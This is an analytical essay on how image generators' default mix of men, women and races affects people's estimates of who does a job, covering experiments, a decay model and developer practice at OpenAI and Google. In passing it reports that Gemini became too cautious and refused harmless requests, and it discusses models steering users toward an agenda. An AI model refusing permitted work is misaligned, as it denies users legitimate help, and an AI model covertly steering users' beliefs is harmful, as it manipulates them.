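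The rest of Kidd and Birhane's argument is about people who want an answer. Participants in the picture experiments weren't looking for information about perukers; researchers chose what they saw. The researchers also didn't try to correct the resulting beliefs, so these experiments don't test the claim that such beliefs are hard to correct. People who ask an image generator for an engineer usually want a picture, not information about engineers. The argument therefore applies better to a chatbot's direct answers than to its incidental depictions of people.

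### How much could the methods explain?

Participants can often work out what a study is about. At the end of a survey that only asked about crime and viewing habits, Meltzer and Schnauber asked 824 people what they thought its purpose was. They excluded from the analysis the 135 people (16%) who correctly said it was about television's influence on perceptions of crime. The share who guessed correctly was probably higher in the experiment with accountants, where people labelled each face's sex first.

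But demand effects can't explain everything that AlDahoul and colleagues found. Participants who labelled six faces in a row as White could guess the purpose just as easily, but their estimates of how many chefs, dietitians or journalists are White didn't rise significantly. The updating model explains this better. If people started out thinking that 70% were White, the all-White set was 30 points above their belief and the varied set was 53 points below it, so the varied set should have had nearly twice the effect.

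The baseline group in that experiment saw no pictures and labelled no faces, so any difference between it and the other groups could come from the labelling as well as from the pictures. A group that labelled six faces without any stated job would have been a better comparison. The difference between the two groups that saw pictures doesn't have this problem, since both did the same task.

Studies that compare two opposite sets of pictures will also report larger effects than studies that compare one set with a baseline, because their effects are the sum of two shifts. This makes Rohrbach's result look larger next to Glickman and Sharot's, where the control group saw fractals. It can't explain the difference between Rohrbach's and Kay's results in the table of weights, because the table divides each effect by the difference between the two sets.

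Nearly all the experiments, including Kay's, questioned people within minutes of showing them the pictures. (The two-week wait in Kay's study came before the pictures.) This timing probably inflates the results, but it doesn't explain why some experiments found larger shifts than others.

Selective publication can exaggerate the results of small experiments, just as it can with small television surveys. If the true effect is d = 0.2, an experiment with 50 people in each of two groups will find a significant effect in the right direction only about 17% of the time. Those significant estimates will average 0.50, because smaller ones don't reach significance. Glickman and Sharot had 100 participants and found a d of 0.46. Their follow-up experiment makes a fluke less likely, but the true effect could still easily be half as large.

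The experiments with pictures are too few and too different to estimate how many unsuccessful ones went unpublished. Selective publication is less of a worry for AlDahoul and colleagues, who registered their plans in advance, and for Sim and colleagues, who published an experiment that failed to confirm their earlier result. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between Kay's and Rohrbach's results. The 95% confidence interval for Kay's weight has an upper limit of about 0.12, while Rohrbach found close to 0.28 in two experiments with nearly 1,400 people in total.

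### Which explanations fit best?

The largest contrast between experiments probably comes from what they measured. In the experiments with the largest shifts, people saw pictures of a group and then answered a question about the same group. Sim and colleagues instead measured an association with brilliance, which would change only if people generalised from physicists and nurses to men and women as a whole. The number of pictures doesn't explain the contrast, since 48 had less effect than six.

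Among experiments that asked for percentages, it is harder to tell whether familiarity or demand effects explain the different results, because Kay's experiment and Rohrbach's differed in both. An experiment that hid its purpose and asked about both familiar and unfamiliar groups would settle this and would not be expensive.

Until someone runs it, the weight of 0.07 seems the better guide to how pictures affect beliefs in everyday life, at least for familiar jobs. Ordinary users don't label the sex of everyone they see, and nobody asks them for a percentage afterward. A weight near 0.3 is more plausible for groups that people rarely meet, but even then it is probably too high for pictures people scroll past.

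## Do the shifts last, and do they add up?

Someone who uses an image generator regularly may see its pictures of engineers every week for years, but nearly all the experiments test people within minutes of a single session. A shift of half a point could matter a lot if most of it lasts until the person next sees such pictures, but it is trivial if it disappears overnight.

### How repeated exposure could add up

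Suppose each week's pictures move a person's estimate by s percentage points, and a fraction ρ (the Greek letter rho) of any shift survives until the following week. The total is s after the first week, s + ρs after the second, and s + ρs + ρ²s after the third. It stops growing when the person loses as much each week as the pictures add, which happens at

total = s / (1 − ρ)

If s is 1 point, the total levels off at 2 points when half of the shift remains after each week, and at 10 points when nine-tenths remains.

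This formula assumes that the pictures always add the same amount. More likely, they add less as the person's estimate approaches what they show. Suppose the pictures show a share of women 20 points away from the person's original estimate, and each week's pictures close 5% of whatever difference remains. The first week still adds 1 point, but later weeks add less, and the total levels off at

total = 0.05 × 20 / (1 − 0.95ρ)

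| Fraction surviving each week (ρ) | Total if every week adds 1 point | Total if the weekly shift shrinks | Weeks to reach 90% of the total in the second column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 point | 1 point | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 points | 1.9 points | 4 |
| 0.9 | 10 points | 6.9 points | 22 |
| 0.99 | 100 points | 16.8 points | 230 |

The 100-point shift in the last row is impossible, because pictures that differ from someone's estimate by 20 points can't move that estimate by 100. The two versions hardly differ when ρ is low.

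ρ also determines how quickly a shift fades once the exposure ends. After four weeks without pictures, about 6% of it would remain at ρ = 0.5, and about 66% at ρ = 0.9. Shifts fade partly because people forget and partly because they meet real engineers and see them on television, so ρ is probably lower for jobs they come across often.

### What is left after a few days

Guilbeault and colleagues gave their participants a second IAT three days after the searches. Only the people who had searched for pictures of occupations still linked men with science significantly more than the control group did.

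If the three groups were equal in size, about 135 people in each took the first IAT. In groups that small, a difference has to be at least about 0.24 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If scores varied as much as in Sim and colleagues' experiments, the immediate difference was about 0.3 standard deviations. So at least three-quarters of the effect probably remained after three days.

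However, nobody took an IAT before the searches. If the picture group happened to have stronger associations from the start, they would have scored higher on both tests even if the searches had no effect. The second test therefore adds less support than it seems to.

Sim and colleagues waited much longer, retesting some participants from their first experiment on the IAT about ten weeks later without showing them any more pictures. They mention this retest only in a footnote and give the details in an appendix.

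A retest of that experiment could hardly establish whether the effect lasts. Even if all of the roughly 170 people in each group had come back, and the immediate effect of the counter-stereotypic pictures (d = 0.29) had not faded at all, the retest would have had less than an 80% chance of detecting it. An 80% chance of detecting an effect half that size would require about 750 people per group.

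Both retests measured implicit associations, so neither shows whether someone who gives a lower estimate of the share of women in a job still does so a few days later.

### The wider record on implicit associations

Much larger experiments on race suggest that changes in IAT scores usually fade quickly. *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences* (Lai, Skinner and colleagues, 2016) tested nine procedures on 6,321 students, none of them Black. The IAT measured how much more readily the students linked good things with White people than with Black people. They took it right after the procedure and again a few days later (on average, 1.9 days in the larger of two experiments and 3.3 in the smaller). The table shows how much each procedure reduced scores compared with a control group.

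| What participants did | Immediate effect (d) | Effect at follow-up (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions for faking the test | 1.03 | 0.03 |
| Imagined a White attacker and a Black rescuer | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Resolved to think "good" whenever they saw a Black face | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Practised pairing admired Black people with good words and infamous White people with bad ones | 0.40 | 0.04 |
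| Played simulated dodgeball with Black teammates against unfair White opponents | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Imagined Black friends and White enemies after a nuclear war | 0.32 | −0.02 |
| Read and wrote in favour of multiculturalism | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Pressed a key when a Black face appeared with a good word | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Saw Black faces with positive words and White faces with negative ones | 0.15 | 0.01 |

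Excluding the instructions for faking, the average effect fell from 0.35 to 0.06, about a sixth of its original size. Given the margins of error, the true fraction could be between zero and roughly 40%. Students who came back sooner showed no more lasting change than those who came back later, so Lai and colleagues concluded that the effects had faded within about a day.

The procedure for faking the test shows why immediate results can mislead. People were instructed to slow down on some pairings and speed up on others, which shouldn't change any real association, yet this procedure had by far the largest immediate effect. In several other procedures, people were instructed to keep a story in mind during the test or to think "Black = good", so some of the immediate effect may have come from people following these instructions.

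The same problem arises with gender stereotypes. *Performance-related feedback as a strategy to overcome spontaneous occupational stereotypes* cites a meta-analysis of training to reduce automatic gender biases. According to the meta-analysis, single-session studies mostly show a change in people's current responses, not necessarily in the underlying stereotypes.

These results are about liking racial groups, so they may not apply to ideas about who does a job. But the procedures were vivid and deliberate. One had participants imagine a stranger assaulting them and throwing them into the trunk of a car. If its effect was nearly gone after two days, a few dozen headshots of engineers probably wouldn't have a lasting effect on the same kind of test.

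Few other studies have checked. In the meta-analysis by Forscher and colleagues, only 38 samples (6.7%) came from studies that followed people over time, and 17 (3.0%) went through an intensive procedure with several sessions. In an earlier version of that database, Lai and colleagues counted 22 studies that tested whether changes outlasted a single session. Nine found lasting changes, seven found no significant lasting change, and six had mixed results.

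### When changes do last

One of the best-known lasting changes came from a training course that treats prejudice as a habit to break. According to *Developing scientifically validated bias and diversity trainings that work*, the course's first trial randomly assigned 91 students to the training or a control group. The trained students' IAT scores fell and were still lower eight weeks later, while the control group's scores didn't fall significantly. Two larger trials confirmed that the training made people more aware of their own biases and more concerned about racial bias in general. But *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care* notes that nobody has reproduced the lasting drop in IAT scores.

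Even if that drop was real, it may have come from continued practice rather than a single exposure. The training taught techniques that people could keep using afterward, such as noticing a stereotypical reaction and replacing it, or thinking of people who defy the stereotype. In the formula's terms, the students may have been adding a new s every week.

A conversation with a chatbot can change a belief for at least two months. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), more than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed. A chatbot then argued against it with evidence that addressed each person's reasons for believing it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was about as large two months later.

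That's much more durable than anything in the table above, perhaps because an argument gives people reasons they can remember and go over again. A picture of a woman engineer gives no reason to think women engineers are common. But conversations don't always have lasting effects. The warmth toward the other party that Lira Luttges and colleagues measured had mostly faded after a week.

### Bias that grew from block to block

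Glickman and Sharot found that further exposure can add to a shift, at least within one task. Participants watched 100 dots move across a screen for one second and estimated what percentage had moved from left to right. They then decided how much weight to give an algorithm's answer compared with their own, before seeing that answer. The researchers had programmed the algorithm to answer about 25 percentage points too high on average.

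In a follow-up, 50 people did this for five blocks of trials. Their estimates were 5 points higher on average than before they worked with the algorithm, and the bias grew by about 1 point per block. If it grew steadily, it was about 3 points in the first block and 7 in the last. People gave each estimate before they saw the algorithm's, so they weren't simply copying it. Another group worked with an accurate algorithm, and their estimates gradually became more accurate.

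A similar pattern appeared in the experiment in which people judged whether sets of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but the AI called about 65% of them sad. Over six blocks with this AI, the share that participants called sad rose from 51% to 61%. People who saw other participants' answers instead showed no such increase.

These results are weak evidence about beliefs about how society is made up. The dots appeared for a second and participants never learned the true percentage, so they could judge their accuracy only by the algorithm's answers. Someone estimating the share of women among engineers can also draw on people they know, the news and years of television.

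The algorithm also repeatedly answered the same question as the participants, whereas a picture of an engineer doesn't contain a percentage. Participants may have learned only that their answers on this scale were too low, which wouldn't affect what they think about anything else.

Finally, the blocks followed one another in a single task, so the bias had little time to fade between them. The experiment shows that the effects of repeated exposure can add up when nearly all of the bias lasts until the next exposure, but not how much would last through a week of ordinary life. Glickman and Sharot leave open whether the bias lasts, though they point out that even temporary effects could matter when so many people use AI. For example, a manager might generate a picture for a job advertisement and read the applications that same afternoon.

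The experiment with pictures of financial managers tested people only before they saw any pictures and after they had seen them all, so it doesn't show whether the hundredth set had any effect beyond that of the first ten.

### Do frequent users hold more sexist views?

Researchers could also look for accumulated effects by comparing people who often use image generators with people who rarely do. Sim and colleagues asked participants how often they used these tools, and frequent users agreed more with sexist statements in both experiments that included these questions. Hostile sexism is open resentment of women, unlike benevolent sexism. The figures for the first experiment are converted from the published effect sizes.

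| Correlated with frequency of use | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that men are more brilliant | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Benevolent sexism | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Hostile sexism | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The two sets of results are almost identical, so the correlation is probably real. It is up to twice as large as the average correlation between watching television and giving the answers that television suggests. But Sim and colleagues say the evidence is only correlational, and there are several other ways to explain it.

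Sex is an obvious candidate, but it can't be the whole explanation. In the first experiment, being a man correlated at about 0.30 with hostile sexism. For sex alone to produce the correlation of 0.21, being a man would have to correlate at about 0.7 with using image generators (0.7 × 0.30 = 0.21), which is implausibly high. For benevolent sexism, where men and women differed much less, that correlation would have to exceed 1, which is impossible.

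Other traits could account for the rest. Frequent users may differ from other people in politics, religion, occupation or the websites they visit. People with more traditional views about women might also be more drawn to image generators, perhaps because of what they want to make with them. Some people also choose high numbers on any scale, so they would report using image generators often and agree with more of the statements, both hostile and flattering.

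We also don't know what the frequent users had generated. Someone who makes dragons and landscapes every day sees few pictures of engineers. If stereotypical pictures of workers caused the sexism, the people who generated the most pictures of workers should be the most sexist, and overall frequency of use should matter less. Records of what people asked for would let researchers check this, but they wouldn't rule out that people with sexist views ask for different things.

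### An experiment that would measure ρ

To measure ρ directly, researchers would need to control what people see for months. They could recruit regular users of an image generator and randomly assign each user a default mix of men and women, which the generator would use whenever a prompt didn't specify sex. One group might get the usual mix and another a mix that matches employment statistics. The generator would record how many people each user saw, and in which jobs.

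Every few weeks, participants would answer a separate survey that asked for the percentage of women in several jobs, hidden among unrelated questions. They would take it at least a week after last using the generator, so that the pictures were no longer fresh in their minds. After six months, everyone would get the same default while the surveys continued. The difference between the groups before the switch would show how far the shifts had added up, and the speed at which their answers converged afterward would reveal ρ.

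A long experiment would also need fewer people than a short one. Suppose individual estimates have a standard deviation of 15 points, and people's earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8. With 500 people per group, researchers who adjusted for the earlier answers could measure the difference between two groups to within about 1.1 points. That is too imprecise to detect a 1-point shift after one week, let alone measure how much of it remains a week later. But it would easily distinguish a total of 1.9 points from one of 6.9, the levels in the table for ρ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9.

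Some participants should answer the questions only at the start and the end. People who are asked every month to estimate the share of women among engineers may start to notice the sex of every engineer they see, or may look up the answer.

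## How much would a deliberate change in model depictions alter beliefs?

Suppose a developer changes an image generator so that women make up 50% of the engineers it depicts instead of 10%. If the weight is 0.07, as in Kay and colleagues' search experiment, people who just looked at the new pictures should estimate a share of women 2.8 percentage points higher than people who looked at the old ones (0.07 × 40). In ordinary life, the difference also depends on how long the change lasts and what share of the pictures of engineers a person sees come from this generator.

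### Three scenarios

Suppose people give a week's pictures of engineers, from all sources, a weight of w, and a fraction ρ of any shift survives until the following week. If the developer's model made a share m of those pictures, the new default raises women's share of everything the person sees by 40 × m points. Over the weeks, the shift levels off at

change in estimate = 40 × m × w / (1 − (1 − w) × ρ)

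| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on a week's pictures (w) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Fraction surviving each week (ρ) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Share of pictures that the model made (m) | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Lasting change in the estimate | 0.04 points | 1.0 point | 16 points |

The three weights are the lower end of the confidence interval from Kay's experiment, the estimate from that experiment, and the figure for legislators from Rohrbach's experiment. The values in the other two rows are guesses, because no experiment has measured either quantity for beliefs about who does a job. A ρ of 0 would fit the large experiments on implicit associations, where most of the change disappeared within days. An m of 50% might fit an illustrator who generates pictures of engineers all the time.

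The calculation also assumes that

- a week's pictures carry as much weight as one page of search results,
- people give generated pictures as much weight as search results,
- users never specify the engineer's sex,
- everything else they see stays the same.

The first three probably make the change look larger than it would be for most users. The last could make it look too small if other developers also changed their models.

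If we start from the middle case and change one row at a time, the estimate ranges from 0.3 to 3.5 points as the weight varies, from 0.6 to 3.4 as the survival varies, and from 0.3 to 2.6 as the model's share varies. A 16-point change requires all three to be high at once, which is unlikely. One point seems a reasonable guess for someone who sees the model's depictions of engineers every week, and the average for the whole population is probably well below that.

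A developer who only wanted accurate pictures would change beliefs much less. About 15% of American engineers are women, so the share of women in the pictures would rise by 5 points, and beliefs would change by 0.13 points in the middle case.

### Do attitudes follow estimates?

A developer trying to shape social norms presumably wants to change people's attitudes as well as their factual estimates. Political scientists have tested whether correcting people's estimates of how many immigrants there are changes their attitudes to immigration. People who overestimate the number tend to view immigration less favourably, so one might expect a correction to improve their views.

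*The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration* (Hopkins, Sides and Citrin, 2019) reports seven survey experiments over 11 years, in which accurate information about the number of immigrants didn't consistently change attitudes toward immigration. Typically, some participants were asked whether they had heard in the news that about 12 of every 100 people in the United States were born abroad. In one experiment, estimates of that share fell by 6 percentage points among people who read the figure and by 11 among those who first made a guess and then saw it corrected, according to Sides's summary on the political science site Good Authority.

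The 2016 version of the paper gives detailed results for four of the experiments. The table compares people who were told the correct figure with people who only guessed. Answers ran from 1 (increase immigration a lot) to 5 (decrease it a lot), so a positive number means the correct figure made people want less immigration.

| Experiment | What people got | Change in attitude | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
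| 2006 | a correction after guessing | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 2008 | the figure alone | −0.29 | 0.14 |
| 2010, first survey | the figure alone | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 2010, second survey | the figure alone | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Three of these results are statistically significant on their own, but they point in different directions. Averaging all four, while allowing the true effect to differ between experiments, gives an effect of 0.06, with a 95% interval of about −0.15 to 0.28. Even at the favourable end of that interval (−0.15), a correction of about 11 points would improve attitudes by only 0.15. At that rate, the one-point change in the middle scenario would improve them by about 0.01 on a five-point scale.

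Hopkins and colleagues also found that the correction worked no better for people who had been further off. This was true even for the quarter of participants with the highest guesses, half of whom had put the share at 50% or more. Telling people how many immigrants lived in their own ZIP code made no difference either.

One explanation is that people's attitudes shape their estimates. Someone who dislikes immigration may overestimate the number of immigrants because a high number fits how they feel, and correcting the number doesn't change the feeling. Someone who thinks women make good engineers may likewise guess that many engineers are women.

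People can also keep an attitude by finding a new reason for it. In *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026) gave Americans correct information about how much Mexican immigrants use welfare, and again attitudes changed little. They attribute this to motivated reasoning and "shifting goalposts".

Immigration is an unusually heated topic, so attitudes toward women in engineering may be easier to change. Even on immigration, some corrections work. Sides cites a study in which giving people a broader set of facts, including how well immigrants do economically and whether they learn English, increased support for immigration.

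Correcting people's beliefs about what others approve of may also work better than correcting their beliefs about how many people are in a group. In an experiment from Esposito's doctoral thesis, with 3,900 young adults in Italy, Sweden and Romania, participants overestimated how far their peers tolerated controlling behaviour in relationships. Learning their peers' actual views made them less supportive of such behaviour. But these participants received direct information about what others approve of, whereas a picture of a woman engineer doesn't show whether anyone approves of her.

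### From a photograph to a job application

Delfino (2021), in *Breaking Gender Barriers*, tested whether a picture affects a real decision. The study used a national recruitment programme for social workers in Britain, where more than 70% of social workers are women. People who had registered an interest got an email inviting them to apply. Most versions included a photograph of a real social worker, randomly either a man or a woman.

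In a separate survey, other people saw the same emails and guessed how many of the next 100 applicants would be women. Their average answer was 73.8 after the woman's photograph and 68.3 after the man's. If we treat the photographs as sets with 100% and 0% women, the 5.5-point difference implies a weight of 0.055, close to Kay's 0.07.

Yet men who saw the man's photograph were no more likely to apply, and Delfino reports the same result in the version published in 2024. Information about the job had more influence. Some people read in the email that 66% of an earlier group of workers had earned top ratings for their dealings with families, while others read that 89% had. Men who saw the lower figure applied 14% more often than men who saw the higher one, possibly because it suggested that a talented person could make a difference.

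The survey asked who would apply after seeing the email, so people may have predicted that the photograph would attract men, without changing their own minds about who does social work. Everyone in the main experiment had already shown an interest in the job, and a picture might matter more to someone who had never considered it. Even so, the photograph changed expectations more than most of the scenarios above would, without changing how men behaved.

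### Does a small effect matter if a billion people use the model?

A developer could accept all this and reply that even a tiny effect becomes important when a billion people see the pictures. In *A Variance Explanation Paradox* (1985), the psychologist Robert Abelson gave the classic argument for taking small effects seriously. He calculated that differences in skill explain about 0.3% of the variation in whether a major league baseball player gets a hit in a single turn at bat. The median guess among psychologists at Yale was 25%.

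Skill still matters a great deal over a season, because hits add up. In 550 turns at bat, a player who succeeds 32% of the time gets 176 hits, while one who succeeds 22% of the time gets 121.

Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, extend the argument from many occasions to many people. They imagine a consultant choosing between two television advertisements that differ in effectiveness by r = 0.05, for an audience of 30 million. Using a conversion they describe, this difference could mean 5 more successes per 100 viewers, or 1.5 million in total. They consider an r of 0.05 very small for a single event but possibly important before long. If estimates of women's share of engineers have a standard deviation of 15 points, an r of 0.05 is a difference of 1.5 points, so the effect in the middle scenario is somewhat smaller than even this benchmark.

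The baseball example works because a hit in April still counts in September, but a shift in someone's estimate of how many engineers are women may be gone by the following week. Abelson says the argument holds only if effects add up in practice, and Funder and Ozer point out that people often get used to a repeated stimulus and stop responding to it.

Later critics think researchers have been too quick to assume that small effects add up. In *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022) argue that anyone who claims this needs evidence, or at least a falsifiable argument. They add that researchers using the IAT have claimed such accumulation without demonstrating it.

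In *Not all effects are indispensable*, Anvari, Kievit and colleagues ask researchers to consider what would weaken an effect outside the laboratory as well as what would strengthen it. Here, meeting real engineers would weaken the effect by pulling people's estimates back toward where they started, but effects can also spread from person to person. Anvari and colleagues cite a trial with 61 million Facebook users in which messages about voting also influenced the recipients' close friends. The effects of generated pictures could spread similarly when users publish them.

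The argument about many people is stronger than the one about many occasions, because a shift in belief only has to last until someone makes a decision. Suppose 10 million students choose a degree while the new default is in use, and the default raises each student's chance of choosing engineering by 0.01 percentage points. That would mean 1,000 more engineering students. Many people would consider that worthwhile for a change that costs the developer little.

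But the 0.01 is invented. If the pictures don't affect what students choose, multiplying by 10 million still gives zero. The total is also zero if the laboratory shift was only a demand effect, since ordinary users have no experimenter to please. Funder and Ozer warn that small effects are more likely than large ones to come entirely from such artefacts, and that distinguishing an r of 0.05 from zero takes about 1,500 people. A large audience is a good reason to run a study that large, but it isn't evidence that the pictures have an effect.

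### Could people conclude that equality has arrived?

Pictures that show more equality than there is might also make people less concerned about the inequality that remains. In *Progress in Women's Representation in Top Leadership Weakens People's Disturbance*, Georgeac and Rattan (2018) found that people who perceived more women at the top of companies were less troubled by the gender pay gap, but no less troubled by wealth inequality in general. They proposed that people generalise from the women at the top to the opportunities of all women, and an experiment with 454 people supported this explanation.

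People's estimates of how many women work in a field may depend on how much the women in the pictures seem to earn, as well as on how many there are. Davidai's *From high compensation to perceived representation* reports eight studies with 2,004 people, which found that a few highly paid women made people overestimate how many women there were, even when the actual share stayed the same. Pictures of women as chief engineers could therefore raise estimates by more than the scenarios suggest.

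Such pictures would add to an existing error about some groups. *Ignorance is Bliss?* (Burden and Ono, 2020) found that most people already overestimate how many women sit in Congress and state legislatures. *The Illusion of Gender Economic Equality* (Onyeador, Hudson and colleagues, 2026) found that Americans overestimate how equal men and women are economically, and that those who do are less supportive of policies against gender inequality. After a correction, the people who had overestimated progress the most supported these policies more.

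This reversal suggests that correcting beliefs about inequality can change attitudes, unlike correcting beliefs about the number of immigrants. Perhaps that's because the size of a pay gap bears directly on whether a policy is needed. However, this evidence is weaker than the randomised experiments on immigration, because it compares people who started with different errors.

People who think the problem is solved may also treat women worse. Begeny, Ryan and colleagues studied British veterinary medicine, where more than half of vets are women (*In some professions, women have become well represented, yet gender bias persists*, 2020). They gave 254 people with management experience in the profession the same performance review, except that the vet was called Mark in some copies and Elizabeth in others. On average, participants recommended a salary 8% higher for Mark. The difference came mainly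 from the 44.5% who thought women in the profession no longer faced discrimination. But the researchers didn't assign these beliefs, so we can't conclude that persuading a fair-minded manager that discrimination is over would make them discriminate.

A developer who expects a shift in beliefs to bring large benefits should also expect it to cause some complacency. If the new default raises estimates by one point, it probably won't make many people think that women have achieved equality, but it won't do much for women in engineering either.

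### Backlash and lost trust

In the 2006 experiment on immigration, people whose guesses were corrected wanted less immigration, which looked like a backlash. Hopkins and colleagues designed the 2010 experiments partly to test for a backlash, and found no consistent pattern. Someone who sees a depiction of a woman engineer is also less likely to feel corrected than someone who has just learned that their guess was wrong.

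The new pictures might instead put off the group that used to dominate them. In Delfino's experiment, women applied 7.5% less often after seeing the man's photograph than after seeing the woman's. It is unknown whether pictures of women would similarly put off men considering engineering.

An occupation could also lose status if people come to associate it with women. In *Are Occupations Associated with Women Devalued?*, Hart described three occupations to Americans as having either mostly women or mostly men. Hart found only modest evidence that this alone affected how valuable the job seemed. The effect was clearer when the description also said that the job required stereotypically feminine traits. A default of 50% women doesn't make engineering look like a women's job, so this risk seems small.

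Users may like the new pictures less even if their beliefs don't change. In a study by Kay and colleagues, people rated pages of image search results for mostly male jobs higher if they showed more men, and pages for mostly female jobs higher if they showed more women. A user who wants a picture of a typical engineer for a slide can be dissatisfied with the first one they get, without changing their estimate of how many engineers are women.

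Kay and colleagues suggest that ratings might recover as people come to see the job as more equal, which seems optimistic given a change of about one point. More practically, they expect that balanced results would lose little in perceived quality if the women looked as professional as the men. In the search results they studied, people of the less common sex tended to look less professional, as in sexualised pictures of construction workers.

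Ratings of search pages are only a rough guide to whether people would trust an image generator. A developer could measure this directly by giving the new default to a random group of users and recording how often they reject the first picture, add "male" to the prompt or stop using the model.

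## Should a model show society as it is or as it might be?

If changing the mix of people an image generator shows by default moves users' estimates by only about a point, the effect on beliefs is a weak reason to prefer one mix to another. Developers still have to choose one, and critics can reasonably ask whether a company should try to change anyone's beliefs.

### What developers have done

In 2022 OpenAI changed its image generator DALL·E 2 to produce pictures of more varied people when a prompt, such as "firefighter", mentions neither race nor gender. OpenAI said in *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* that it aimed to reflect the diversity of the world's population. In the company's own evaluation, users were 12 times as likely as before to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. This measures how varied the pictures seemed, not how accurate they were.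 The aim is also ambiguous, since about half of the world's people are women but far fewer than half of its firefighters are.

In February 2024, Google suspended its chatbot Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people, three weeks after introducing it. Gemini had shown racially diverse people as Nazi-era German soldiers and non-white people as the Founding Fathers of the United States, according to MobileSyrup's *Google admits to its Gemini image generator struggles* (2024). In a note to staff quoted by Michigan Public (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the offence and bias in Gemini's responses "completely unacceptable".

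In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) explained that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning made no allowance for prompts where a range is clearly wrong, and the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. By this account, Google was trying to give users what they wanted rather than to shape norms, although users couldn't have told the difference from the pictures.

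Gemini's mistakes were about particular groups whose composition is known. A single picture of an unnamed present-day engineer can't be wrong in this way, because there are real engineers of both sexes and every race, though the mix across many pictures can be inaccurate.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives figures for that mix. A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model and what it found. OpenAI ran prompts such as "a doctor" and "a happy person" 20 times each on GPT-4o's built-in image generator and compared the results with those of the older DALL·E 3.

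| Prompts for one person | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures showing men | 86% | 79% |
| Pictures showing White people | 90% | 67% |
| Prompts that produced both sexes | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that produced more than one racial group | 52% | 85% |

For 54% of the prompts, all of GPT-4o's pictures showed people of the same sex. By comparison, a random sample of 20 American engineers would include at least one woman 96% of the time, since women make up about 15% of the profession. OpenAI also tested prompts such as "the founding fathers", where variety would be a mistake, and GPT-4o's pictures matched expectations 97% of the time.

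OpenAI writes that these figures don't imply a single "correct" balance of sexes or races. But one of its key measures of progress, Shannon entropy, does favour a particular balance. If p is women's share of the pictures, then

entropy = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The score ranges from 0, when everyone shown is the same sex, to 1, when the shares are equal. An accurate set of pictures of American engineers would score 0.61, and so would a set with 85% women. GPT-4o averaged only 0.27, so for now a higher score mostly means less lopsided pictures. OpenAI doesn't expect to reach either extreme. But a company that kept raising the score would end up with equal shares in every job, including nursing, without having argued for them.

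OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 contains no comparable figures, and neither does the one for Images 2.5.

OpenAI's general rules for its models bear more directly on whether a model should shape norms. Its *Model Spec* (2025) forbids a model to steer users, directly or indirectly, "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", and lists selective emphasis as one form of steering. It describes an AI assistant's goal as "to assist humanity, not to shape it". Under a separate fairness rule, models should not favour anyone because of protected traits when they help with decisions, but they should also not avoid discussing real differences between groups. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026 and mention no change to these rules.

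Read literally, the rule about agendas covers the assistant's own aims, not those the company builds into it. A company that had its model depict half of all engineers as women in order to change people's minds could defend itself with this reading, but it would still have trouble explaining how this differs from shaping humanity. OpenAI has published tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec, but these have so far covered only text, so they provide no evidence about pictures.

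### How developers change a default

The simplest method is to rewrite the prompt. When a user describes a person without giving a sex or race, a program picks these at random, using odds the developer sets, and adds them before the prompt reaches the model. "An engineer" might become "a woman engineer" 15% or 50% of the time, depending on the odds. The model stays the same, so the developer can set a different share for each job and change it quickly. OpenAI's description of its 2022 change fits this method, because the change worked "at the system level" and only when the prompt didn't specify race or gender.

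However, the program has to recognise when the context already settles who should appear. A rule that adds a random ethnicity to every prompt about soldiers will produce the kind of picture that embarrassed Google. (Raghavan mentions only "tuning", so Gemini's errors may have had another cause.)

Developers can also change the training data, since generators learn to match the mix of people in it. Sometimes they do this by accident. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how filtering the training pictures created or amplified demographic biases, with "a ceo" as an example prompt. The company corrected for the filter's effect but not for biases in the original data. For DALL·E 3, it loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent pictures. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that this reduced the model's bias against showing women, who had appeared disproportionately often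 in the pictures the filters removed.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. AlDahoul and colleagues used it to make their twelve variants of Stable Diffusion XL, and OpenAI said in 2025 that it planned to add more diverse examples at this stage. Fine-tuning doesn't require hidden words in the prompt, but it gives the developer less exact control over the share of each group in the output than prompt rewriting does, so the developer has to audit the output to measure those shares.

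### Is any default neutral?

One argument for choosing a default deliberately is that no default is neutral. The DALL·E filters, which were aimed at sexual pictures, changed how often women appeared in ordinary ones. In Snyder's *ChatGPT made pictures of 1,125 people at work*, ChatGPT pictured several Black, Asian and Latino people as White and, when asked about its assumptions, often described a male or light-skinned figure as a "neutral" choice. A model's explanation of its own output is poor evidence of what caused that output, but the wording reflects a familiar habit of treating one group as people in general. Under such a default, typing "engineer" produces a man, and a user has to type "woman engineer" to get a woman.

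A developer can't escape responsibility by leaving a model alone, but that doesn't make all defaults equally partisan. A newspaper editor has to put some story on the front page, but choosing the most important one is different from choosing the one that helps a favoured candidate.

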